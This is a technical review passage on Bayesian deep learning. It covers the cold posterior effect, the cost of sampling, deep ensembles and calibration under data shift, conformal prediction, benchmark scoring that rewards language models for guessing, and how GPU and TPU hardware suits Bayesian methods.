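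When the data come from the assumed prior and likelihood, T = 1 gives the best predictions on average. So if cold posteriors predict better, the inference, the prior or the likelihood is wrong.

They first looked for errors in the inference. On small networks with artificial data drawn from the prior, their sampler agreed closely with HMC, and both did best at T = 1. Changing the batch size on the real data did not remove the effect. The prior looked more suspicious, because a typical network drawn from it put nearly all images into the same few classes, but adjusting its variance did not help. They also found that several earlier papers on sampling had used cold posteriors, in at least one case because of a programming mistake. They questioned the point of approximating the true posterior more accurately if it predicts badly.

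### What the later explanations settled

Izmailov and colleagues had used T = 1 throughout and found that it worked well, so they reran the code from the 2020 paper to find out why the results differed. The main cause was data augmentation, the common practice of randomly flipping and shifting training images so that the network learns to ignore such changes. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5 to 91.1 percent with augmentation, but lowered it from 86.9 to 85.2 percent without augmentation. They could not reproduce the poor result on film reviews, and got 85.5 percent at T = 1 where Wenzel and colleagues had reported 81.

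Augmentation causes the sampler to give the training data too little weight. Suppose each photograph has ten variants and the sampler picks one at random on each pass. Over many passes, the photograph's effective likelihood is the product of the ten variants' likelihoods, each raised to the power 1/10. The ten variants therefore count as a single observation, although together they provide more information about the right classifier than one picture does. The resulting posterior is too wide and fits the training data poorly, and cooling narrows it again.

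T = 1/10 is not the right correction, because ten versions of one frog image carry less information than images of ten different frogs. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) models the correlations between variants and proves that, in simplified settings, a suitable temperature gives exactly the correct posterior.

Kapoor and colleagues found another problem in how the standard likelihood treats label noise. People checked the CIFAR labels carefully, so nearly all are right, but the usual likelihood for classification cannot express this. Suppose every set of probabilities over C classes is equally plausible before the model sees a label. After one label, the average probability of the labeled class is only 2/(C + 1), by the same arithmetic that gave 4/5 for the coin. With 100 classes that is 2/101, so the model would be about 2 percent confident in a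 label that is almost certainly correct. The network's own prior changes this figure in practice, but nobody knows exactly how.

Cooling the likelihood counts each label 1/T times, so the average becomes (1 + 1/T)/(C + 1/T). At T = 1/100 it is about 50 percent. A cold posterior can therefore represent a true belief that the labels are reliable. Kapoor and colleagues represented this belief directly, using a likelihood with an adjustable noise level. At T = 1, this likelihood matched or beat cold posteriors, even with data augmentation.

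Other results are harder to reconcile. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, built augmentation into the likelihood in several principled ways and still found that cold posteriors did better. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci (2021) produced the effect separately with augmentation, artificially curated labels and a bad prior, and expected no simple fix. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) concludes that the effect has several causes, all of which seem to involve either underfitting or overestimating the noise in the labels. The effect also appears outside classification, as *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that colder posteriors were associated with better play in simplified Atari games. Arbel and colleagues still say the effect is not completely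 explained.

Work since 2020 shows that, without augmentation, the true posterior of a deep network predicts better than ordinary training. This refutes the broad claim that it predicts worse, but much of the practical challenge remains. Wenzel and colleagues trained an ordinary network with augmentation to 92.2 percent accuracy in 200 passes through the data, while HMC without augmentation reached 89.6 percent after 20 million. The comparison isn't exact, because HMC used fewer images and a slightly different network, but a developer choosing between methods would care about the best result each can achieve.

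Sommer and Rügamer list the cold posterior effect among the misconceptions about sampling. They attribute much of it to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood "rather than a flawed target distribution". But the likelihood and the prior together define the target, so a wrong likelihood misspecifies it.

Ordinary training is less sensitive to this kind of mistake. Counting every toss of the coin ten times leaves the peak of the likelihood at θ = 1 but moves the Bayesian average from 0.80 to 0.97, so a method that averages has to weight the evidence correctly. This would be a serious problem for Scientist AI too. If it treats a thousand news stories copied from one press release as independent observations, it will be far too confident.

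### Does sampling now cost about as much as training?

Sommer and Rügamer argue that computing time is no longer a good objection to sampling. Sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as long as optimization, they write, but now takes roughly as long as the training run that provides its starting point. The older figure is plausible, since in the 2021 experiments one SGLD chain made 20 times as many passes as ordinary training, and five chains together made 100 times as many.

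Their evidence includes a table of results from recent papers. One row concerns the fine-tuning of a language model, Llama 3, and the other three are image classifiers:

| Network and dataset | Weights | Measure | Non-sampling baseline | Sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Log predictive density (higher is better) | −0.30 (deep ensemble) | −0.26 |
| | | Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.91 |
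| Vision Transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Log predictive density | −0.99 (deep ensemble) | −0.77 |
| | | Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 0.56 (averaged weights) | 0.31 |
| | | Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.014 | 0.005 |

In these experiments, sampling clearly improved the predicted probabilities, but it improved accuracy only slightly or not at all. The first two rows come from *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* by Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026). For ResNet-18, they trained eight networks in the ordinary way and started a chain from each. Each chain took 15,000 steps with batches of 512 images, or about 150 passes through the data, compared with 20 million passes in each HMC chain. They kept 100 networks from each chain.

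The sampler moves at constant speed and gets its randomness from batch noise. Instead of using the usual acceptance test, it rejects the roughly 2 percent of steps with the largest energy errors. A version without this rejection step fell to 10 percent accuracy, no better than guessing.

Most of the reduction in compute comes from starting at a trained network and staying nearby. The result describes the neighborhoods of eight solutions, which are not guaranteed to represent the whole posterior. Sommer and Rügamer accept that nobody can guarantee convergence at this scale, and argue that an imperfect sample still beats a Gaussian. That is reasonable, but researchers have found a less demanding calculation that is often good enough, not a way to do the calculation attempted in 2021 with a hundred-thousandth of the compute.

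In *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo* (2025), Liang, Lukens and colleagues started chains from the prior, without the head start, and used full-dataset gradients. Sampling the true posterior took more than ten times as long as finding a point estimate, however many processors they used in parallel. When they gave HMC only about as much time as ordinary training, it classified 78 percent of a set of handwritten digits correctly, against 92 percent for the point estimate. They recovered the lost accuracy by centering the prior on an already trained network, which changed the posterior they were sampling. They did not test samplers that use small batches, so the result does not directly contradict Sommer and Rügamer. Paulin and colleagues, the source of the 73-million-weight row, did use small batches, but still write that sampling large models "undeniably adds substantial overload in comparison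 to optimization".

The claim of parity also depends on the baseline. Sommer and colleagues suggest spending about half of the original training budget on sampling. Eight chains then take about 12 times as much compute as training one network, or 16 times if sampling takes as long as training. That is 50 to 100 percent more compute than a deep ensemble of eight networks. So sampling is approaching parity with ensembles, but not with the single point estimate that most developers train and that Papamarkou and colleagues set as the standard in 2024.

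For ResNet-18, the ensemble in the table had the same number of starting networks but no sampling phase, so sampling used more computation. Sommer and Rügamer do report a test in which the competing methods had at least as much time as sampling. In that test, one chain matched an ensemble of 35 networks and finished sooner, but each network had only three hidden layers of 16 units, or about 700 weights. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025), one of the papers they cite on running time, also used mostly networks with 16-unit layers, and its image classifiers were no bigger than LeNet-5, a 1990s design.

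The ResNet-18 results also don't show a sudden advance in 2026, because an equally good sampler for that network was available by 2020 and hadn't changed how people train networks. Sommer and colleagues tested this older sampler, a cyclical version of SGLD with some extra steps for exploration. It scored −0.258 with 91.4 percent accuracy, and the new sampler scored −0.260 with 91.35 percent. The new method did bring useful improvements elsewhere: it did somewhat better on the Vision Transformer and was easier to tune on a small language model.

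Size remains the largest gap. In Sommer and Rügamer's table, the largest network whose weights were all sampled has 73 million weights, and they acknowledge that typical uses involve only millions. The small version of Llama 3 has 8 billion, about 110 times as many, and Kimi K2, an open-weight language model released in 2025, has about a trillion, nearly 14,000 times as many. The language model that Sommer and colleagues sampled had 10.8 million weights and predicted a modern English version of Shakespeare one character at a time. Sampling improved its predictions, but the experiment is little evidence of how the method would behave in a model a thousand or a hundred thousand times as large.

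Even if training took the same amount of computation, predicting with the samples would take much more than predicting with an ordinary network. The ResNet-18 experiment produced 800 networks, and a full Bayesian average runs every one of them for each prediction. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that prediction with modern sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with an ordinary one, and they call for research on compressing the samples. They answer the objection that nobody could store many copies of a model like GPT-5 by saying that a company able to train one could afford the storage. At 4 bytes per weight, 800 copies of a trillion-weight model would take up 3,200 terabytes, which a large company could buy. Running 800 such models to answer each question would be much harder to justify. Scientist AI's Predictor is supposed to avoid this by learning to output the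 averaged probability in a single pass.

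## Deep ensembles and the benchmarks that uncertainty did not move

Sampling gave image classifiers better probabilities but little or no extra accuracy. This was unlikely to attract much attention, because machine learning researchers have mostly ranked image classifiers, and later language models, by accuracy. A better uncertainty estimate doesn't change a model's rank unless it changes which answer gets the highest probability. Developers who wanted better uncertainty estimates also had simple ways to get them, most of which were only loosely Bayesian or not Bayesian at all.

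### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Suppose two classifiers each check 1,000 X-rays for fractures and get 900 right. Classifier A is 99 percent confident in every answer. Classifier B is 99 percent confident in 800 answers, of which 792 are right, and 54 percent confident in the other 200, of which 108 are right.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
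| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0 |
| Log predictive density (higher is better) | −0.47 | −0.18 |
| Errors made with less than 90% confidence | 0 of 100 | 92 of 100 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. The two classifiers have the same accuracy, but a hospital that sent every answer with less than 90 percent confidence to a radiologist would catch 92 of B's errors and none of A's.

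If the developer lowered A's confidence to 90 percent on every X-ray, A's calibration error would fall to zero, but the hospital still wouldn't know which X-rays to check. For this reason, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a study of language models, also measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

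### Temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Temperature scaling makes exactly this kind of correction. A classifier computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Ordinary classifiers use T = 1. After training, the developer picks the T that gives the best log predictive density on held-back examples. When classifier A is 99 percent confident, the scores of its two classes differ by 4.6. Setting T = 2.09 shrinks that gap to 2.2, which corresponds to 90 percent confidence. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so accuracy stays the same. (This temperature acts on a network's outputs, whereas the temperature of a cold posterior acts on the distribution over weights.) In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that calibration had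 worsened even as classification error fell, and that adjusting T was often the most effective fix.

Many developers already trained networks with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. They normally turned dropout off when the network made predictions. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves dropout on, runs the network several times on the same input and averages the results. The paper showed that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model built from layers of Gaussian processes. A developer could therefore get a rough posterior from an existing network trained with dropout, though each prediction took several passes.

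The third method, deep ensembles, came from DeepMind. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommended training about five networks on the same data and averaging their predicted probabilities. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order. Giving each network its own random sample of the data, as is common with other kinds of model, made the results worse. Such a sample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples, and neural networks benefit from seeing them all.

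When the networks predict a number, each one outputs a mean and a variance. Suppose one network predicts that a patient will stay in hospital for 10 days and another predicts 14, each with a variance of 1. The ensemble's mean is 12 and its variance is 5, of which 4 comes from the disagreement between the networks.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that ensembles matched or beat Monte Carlo dropout. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a single network got 22.2 percent of the test images wrong, an ensemble of five got 19.1 percent wrong and an ensemble of ten got 18.7 percent wrong. Ensembles could therefore improve a leaderboard ranking, and competitors in image recognition contests already used them for that purpose. But the ranking improved because ensembles were more accurate, and their better uncertainty estimates were a by-product.

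Lakshminarayanan and colleagues described their method as non-Bayesian. A Bayesian average weights each hypothesis by how well it explains the data, so with enough data nearly all the weight goes to one of them. An ensemble weights its members equally, which can be better if every hypothesis is wrong. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 0.2 or 0.8, with equal prior probability. If 55 of 100 tosses come up heads, the second hypothesis is about a million times as probable as the first, and the Bayesian forecast is about 0.8. A plain average of the two gives 0.5, which is correct. Other researchers regard ensembles as a crude form of Bayesian averaging, because networks trained from different starts tend to reach different peaks of the posterior.

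### Calibration on damaged images

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), from Google, was the largest early comparison of these methods. The researchers trained classifiers on clean data and tested them on increasingly altered data. For photographs, they used 16 kinds of damage, such as blurring and fog, at five intensities, which gave 80 altered versions of each test set. They also tested classifiers of handwritten digits, newsgroup posts, ad clicks and bacterial DNA. Each ensemble had ten networks.

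The table gives the expected calibration error on the damaged photographs. The median is the error for a typical kind of damage, and a quarter of the altered test sets had errors above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
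| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference, most layers | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Ensembles did best overall, and their lead was largest where the damage was severe, although dropout was slightly better calibrated on CIFAR-10 in the median case. On ImageNet, dropout was better calibrated than ordinary training but had a worse Brier score. That score measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so it also penalizes vague predictions. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble.

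Variational inference, the most explicitly Bayesian method in the comparison, clearly performed best on handwritten digits. But Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet and on the text model, and it performed so badly on the advertising data that they left it out of the main charts. On most of the corrupted photographs, applying it only to the last layer, a popular way to save computation, did no better than ordinary training. The comparison did not include exact sampling, but when Izmailov and colleagues later ran it on CIFAR-10, it also did worse than an ensemble on corrupted images.

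Every method became less reliable as the data moved further from the training set, and good calibration on clean data did not predict good calibration on altered data. On the advertising data, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction. In the DNA test, which mixed familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, even the best method was right less than 65 percent of the time when it was at least 90 percent confident. This is discouraging for any system meant to recognize unfamiliar dangers, including Scientist AI, because a developer can't establish its calibration on familiar questions and assume the result carries over.

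### One larger network instead of five

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. A developer with that much computation could train one larger network instead. Ovadia and colleagues tried something similar on CIFAR-10 by doubling the number of filters in each layer, which roughly quadruples the computation. On images with medium or heavy damage, the larger network was no more accurate or better calibrated than the original.

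*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found instead that a single larger network can match an ensemble. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks had the same Brier score as one wider network, both on the CIFAR-10 test set (0.084) and on a new set of photographs that other researchers had collected in the same way (0.210). The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one. Across 434 single networks and ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, performance on familiar photographs predicted performance on unfamiliar ones, and ensembles had no additional advantage.

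The two results conflict less than they seem to. Abe and colleagues relied mainly on natural changes in the data, and their results were less consistent on artificially corrupted data, which Ovadia and colleagues had used. They also chose the wider network because it performed as well as the ensemble, so their experiment shows that one network can match an ensemble, but not that it can do so for the same money. They say the choice between the two depends on the developer's budget, and cite work on both sides, including a 2020 paper by Dan Kondratyuk and colleagues called *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models*. For small image classifiers, then, an ensemble may well be better value, but developers of leading language models have generally put their training budgets into one large network.

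Abe and colleagues also questioned whether disagreement within an ensemble measures epistemic uncertainty. They split an ensemble's total uncertainty into two parts:

ensemble uncertainty = disagreement + average uncertainty of the members

where the uncertainty of a prediction is 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities. If two networks both give a cat and a dog 50 percent each, the total is 0.5 and all of it comes from the members. If one is certain of the cat and the other is certain of the dog, the total is again 0.5, but all of it is disagreement. Researchers often interpret the first case as an ambiguous picture and the second as a lack of knowledge.

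If that were right, unfamiliar images should cause extra disagreement even among images on which the individual networks are equally unsure. Abe and colleagues found almost no such effect. They did find it in a small regression problem where they could compute the exact posterior. This counts in favor of Bayesian inference, and it suggests that an ensemble can predict well without being able to distinguish ignorance from noise, an ability almost no benchmark measures.

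### Conformal prediction and repeated answers

For some purposes, even five training runs are unnecessary, because conformal prediction can add a guarantee to an existing model. Suppose a model predicts delivery times, and its owner has records of 99 past deliveries that were not in its training data. The owner computes the size of the model's error on each delivery and finds that the 90th smallest is 6 minutes. For the next delivery, the owner reports the model's prediction plus or minus 6 minutes.

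If the next delivery resembles the past ones, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds without a prior and even if the model is bad, although a bad model gives wide ranges.

Fortuin's objection that the guarantee holds only on average can matter a lot. If 90 percent of deliveries are in the city and the range covers 95 percent of those, it can cover just 45 percent of rural deliveries and still reach 90 percent overall. The guarantee also fails if conditions change, such as when a bridge closes. So conformal prediction takes the least work and is most reliable where future cases resemble past ones, which is also where temperature scaling works well.

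Users of a language model can also gauge its uncertainty with little effort by asking the same question several times. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A user who saw all three would know not to trust any of them.

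*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, turned this into an automatic check. The model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. The researchers tested the check on four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 4,326 short factual questions. It reduced errors for every model without changing the weights, but it also lowered every model's accuracy because it suppressed some correct answers. It can't catch a mistake that a model makes every time, though a different model might not make the same mistake.

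### A guess earns more than an honest blank

Kalai's argument centers on that loss of accuracy. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of being right about a date. If the benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, a guess scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing still scores higher if the chance is only 3 percent. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, declining to answer is never the best policy, however low the model's confidence.

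"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer with some invented details. The paper argues that adding a few special tests for false statements won't help much if all the prominent tests reward guessing.

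They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating this rule in the question. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so a guess with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average. The 2026 paper applied this rule to the same four models, and their ordinary answers scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A program that always declined to answer would have scored higher than all four. When the question stated the rule, the consistency check raised scores at every penalty, including zero, where the researchers used the second answer to pick the better of the two.

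The experiment shows that which method looks better depends on the scoring rule. Similarly, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on these factual questions, even though more than three quarters of its answers were wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors. The experiment doesn't show that developers would build different models if the rules changed, though they clearly pay attention to scores.

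Language models can start out well calibrated, because the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, minimizes a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But a model with good probabilities can still state falsehoods. If it has never seen someone's birthday, it may reasonably spread its probability over all 365 days, but any single date it gives will almost certainly be wrong and will leave out the uncertainty that was in its probabilities. This suggests that much of the benefit of a Bayesian system could come from asking an ordinary model for its probabilities and training it to report them honestly.

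### Have the incentives changed?

Some benchmarks have started to penalize wrong answers more than declining to answer, mainly in tests of factual knowledge. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced one that subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining, then rescales the result so that 100 is perfect. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported that only three models scored above zero, and that the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. The newer version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, so the real improvement was probably larger.

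Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent. Its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22 percent of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59 percent right and only 5 percent wrong, and mostly declined the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 is well ahead on accuracy alone, but Gemini 4 Carbon would be ahead under any penalty above roughly half a point per error, assuming neither model changed its answers. Unlike the two X-ray classifiers, these models are real products, and customers can now see the difference in a public ranking.

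Researchers have also begun to train for calibration directly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* is one of several recent papers on rewards that depend on a model's stated confidence as well as its answer. A simple reward of this kind gives one point for a correct answer, then subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if it reports 30 percent, and −0.27 if it reports 90 percent. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests calibration with private questions, which makes it harder to game.

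Most of the older incentives remain, however. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (September 2026) examined four benchmarks and found that none rewarded declining to answer. It also notes that developers train models on some benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, for example, can reward a model only for a number that matches the answer key, which doesn't encourage it to admit that it can't solve a problem. Stanford HAI noted in its *AI Index Report 2026* that developers of leading models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks.

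If this change leads customers to pay for reliable probabilities, Scientist AI would have a market because it is designed to produce them. But it would compete with existing language models whose developers have trained them to decline to answer. Scientist AI would need to do better than those models on questions that a factual benchmark can't easily cover, such as whether a new action would cause harm, where nobody has an answer key to train on.

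### Decisions, new data and small datasets

Defenders of Bayesian methods reply that researchers have been using the wrong tests. According to Fortuin and colleagues, participants in the 2024 Dagstuhl seminar wanted to move beyond image benchmarks and judge a system by the quality of the decisions it supports. Such a test could compare the X-ray classifiers by how much their errors and reviews cost a hospital. Suppose a radiologist's review costs $20 and always catches an error, while a missed error costs $1,000. With classifier A, the hospital does best to review every X-ray, which costs $20,000. With classifier B, it can review only the 200 doubtful X-rays and accept eight missed errors, for a total of $12,000.

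This is a good argument for measuring uncertainty, but the hospital would save the same $8,000 if classifier B were an ensemble. The seminar's participants conceded that other methods can sometimes quantify uncertainty. Bayesian optimization is still the best evidence that Bayesian methods in particular improve decisions.

Bayesian methods have a stronger case when a model learns from a stream of new data, because a point estimate doesn't record how much evidence supports it. The maximum likelihood estimate of a coin's probability of heads is 1 both after three straight heads and after 300. If a tail then comes up, the Bayesian forecast from a uniform prior falls from 0.80 to 0.67 in the first case but only from 0.997 to 0.993 in the second. Someone who had kept only the point estimate couldn't tell how far to move it. In a neural network, the same problem can cause training on new data to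 erase what the network learned from old data.

The argument for Bayesian methods in sequential learning is stronger than the evidence at scale. In late 2024, the participants were still calling for sequential learning benchmarks that would be hard for ordinary deep learning but manageable for Bayesian methods. Language models have also made sequential learning less pressing, since a developer can often put new information into the prompt instead of updating the weights.

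The most familiar argument for Bayesian methods is that they suit small datasets, and participants named data efficiency as one of the methods' main strengths. But the choice of prior also matters most when data are scarce, because a small dataset can do little to correct a bad one. The uniform and bell-shaped priors gave forecasts of 0.80 and 0.57 after three heads, but would give 0.997 and 0.969 after 300. Scientist AI would often have little data, because some of the harms it is supposed to prevent have rarely or never happened.

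## Hardware and software built for point estimates

Developers kept training point estimates partly because benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and perhaps also because their computers suited point estimates better. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win "because it is suited to the available software and hardware" and not because it is better than the alternatives. If Bayesian deep learning lagged for this reason, its slow progress would be weak evidence about its merits, and better-suited chips might revive it. Scientist AI would face the same handicap if it needed chips that nobody makes.

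### How neural networks lost and then won

Hooker's main example is neural networks. The first paper on backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradients for training, appeared in 1963, and by 1989 researchers had combined it with deep convolutional networks. But they did not find suitable hardware until the early 2000s, about four decades after the first paper. Earlier processors worked through instructions one by one and fetched data through a narrow channel to memory, so large matrix multiplications were slow. Graphics processors (GPUs), designed for video games and animation, could do many multiplications at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

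Hooker cites estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so designers optimize for methods that are already commercially successful, which reinforces those methods' advantage. Capsule networks, an unusual type of image classifier, for example, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that the dominance of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, could lead chip designers to neglect alternatives.

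Hooker concedes it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. For Bayesian methods, researchers can at least check which operations existing chips perform poorly.

### Which Bayesian operations fit badly

GPUs run threads in groups of 32 or 64 that all execute the same instruction at once, and TPUs multiply whole matrices in one instruction. Both work best on large amounts of parallel, low-precision arithmetic. Ordinary training suits them well because each step multiplies large matrices for a small batch of examples and can tolerate rounding errors.

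The acceptance test in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is much less tolerant of rounding error. It compares the log posterior at the old and new weights, which can be enormous numbers that differ only slightly. *Running Markov Chain Monte Carlo on Modern Hardware and Software* (Sountsov, Carroll and Hoffman, 2024) points out that a standard 32-bit number has only 24 bits of precision, so errors of 1 or more appear once the log posterior exceeds about 16.8 million in magnitude.

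Suppose the log posterior is about −20 million, as it could be for a model fitted to 10 million words with an average loss of 2 per word. If a proposal lowers it by 0.7, the sampler should accept with probability exp(−0.7), or about 50 percent. But 32-bit numbers of that size are 2 apart, so the computed drop is either 0 or 2, and the acceptance probability becomes 100 percent or 14 percent. A chain can also get stuck at weights whose log posterior was rounded up. Sountsov and colleagues recommend computing the difference for each data point before summing, which takes some tedious programming but no new hardware.

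The steps of a chain must run in order because each one starts where the last one ended. Running many chains in parallel helps only partly, since each needs a warm-up period before its samples are usable. If the warm-up takes 1,000 steps and the user wants 1,000 samples, a single chain takes 2,000 steps. With a hundred chains producing ten samples each, every chain runs for 1,010 steps, so the user waits about half as long but the computer does about 50 times as much work. Ordinary training is also sequential, so sampling is at a disadvantage only to the extent that it needs more steps.

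GPUs also waste computation when chains running in lockstep need different numbers of steps. The No-U-Turn sampler, a popular version of HMC, chooses the length of each path automatically. If one chain needs 10 steps and its neighbor needs 1,000, the GPU computes 1,000 steps for both and discards 990 of the first chain's.

Full-data gradients take a lot of compute, but they run well on parallel hardware. In the HMC experiment by Izmailov and colleagues, each TPU chip handled only 80 images, an ordinary batch size. The experiment took a lot of compute because it needed so many gradients.

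Keeping many copies of the weights is harder to avoid. A GPU can load one network's weights from memory and apply them to a whole batch of questions, but to average over ten sampled networks, it has to load ten sets.

### Methods that fit the hardware and still lost

Hardware does not seem to be the main obstacle to Bayesian deep learning, because even the Bayesian methods most similar to ordinary training have not caught on. Stochastic-gradient samplers use the same small batches and matrix products as ordinary training, and just add noise. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024) shows that a broad family of these samplers turns into versions of gradient descent when the temperature is zero. The paper's software library, posteriors, uses the same code for both, and each step takes essentially the same amount of computation.

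Deep ensembles fit even better, because their members can train on separate machines without communicating. But neither approach replaced the single network, since both usually took several times as much computation for benefits that most benchmarks didn't measure. Papamarkou and colleagues add that even leading companies have trouble getting enough GPUs to train one large model, so they have few to spare for training several in parallel.

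MCMC can also run well on a GPU. Sountsov and colleagues at Google DeepMind fitted a model with about 50 unknowns to the credit records of 1,000 people. Drawing 64,000 samples with HMC took 27 seconds on a 28-core processor and 2.4 seconds on a GPU. They conclude that parallel chips suit MCMC and that statisticians have been slow to use them, typically running only four to eight chains on ordinary processors. Lao, Suter and colleagues (2020) had already described *tfp.mcmc*, a Google toolkit that could run 100 chains at once. However, a model with 50 unknowns leaves most of a GPU free for extra chains, whereas a single chain for a large neural network may fill it.

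### Li's case for designing algorithms around the chips

Yingzhen Li thinks Bayesian researchers could have done much more with the hardware they had. In her talk at the 2024 Dagstuhl seminar, which Fortuin and colleagues summarize, she said the field had "largely ignored" designing algorithms and hardware together. She based her forecast that Bayesian networks would soon need no more computing resources than ordinary ones partly on a method she had helped to develop.

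*Sparse Uncertainty Representation in Deep Learning with Inducing Weights* (Ritter, Kukla and colleagues, 2021) gives each layer a small extra matrix and places the approximate posterior mainly on that matrix. Each time the network runs, a formula expands the small matrix into a random draw of the layer's full weights. An ordinary layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs stores a million weights, while the Bayesian version with a 64-by-64 matrix stores about 136,000 numbers, most of them for the expansion formula.

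Ritter and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50, an image classifier. These are the results for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes:

| Method | Stored numbers, relative to one ordinary network | Accuracy | Calibration error (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 100% | 75.7% | 0.197 |
| Deep ensemble | 100% for each member | 79.3% | 0.065 |
| Ensemble of small matrices | about 24% | 76.0% | 0.011 |

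The method greatly improved calibration while using a quarter of the storage, but an ordinary ensemble was still more than three percentage points more accurate. The method did not save computation, because the chip still has to expand the weights and then do the full matrix products for every draw.

Li said in 2024 that her newer work had also brought the theoretical number of operations below that of an ordinary network, but that she had yet to turn this into shorter running times. Doing so would require using GPUs more efficiently. Hooker describes a similar problem with pruning, which removes individual weights from a network. Pruning reduces the arithmetic in theory, but the chips of 2020 mostly could not take advantage of the missing weights.

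Li's forecast had not come true for sampling by 2026, when predicting with sampled networks still took far more computation than predicting with an ordinary one. Her argument is good evidence that neglect of hardware made some Bayesian methods need more computation than necessary, but it doesn't explain why developers passed over stochastic-gradient samplers and ensembles, which already ran well on their chips.

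### The software gap

Hooker's lottery includes software. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers favored the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which were good for logic but awkward for neural networks, so neural network researchers mostly wrote low-level code. Bayesian deep learning has had a milder version of this problem. Papamarkou and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it still took more effort than an off-the-shelf deep learning model, which limited its adoption.

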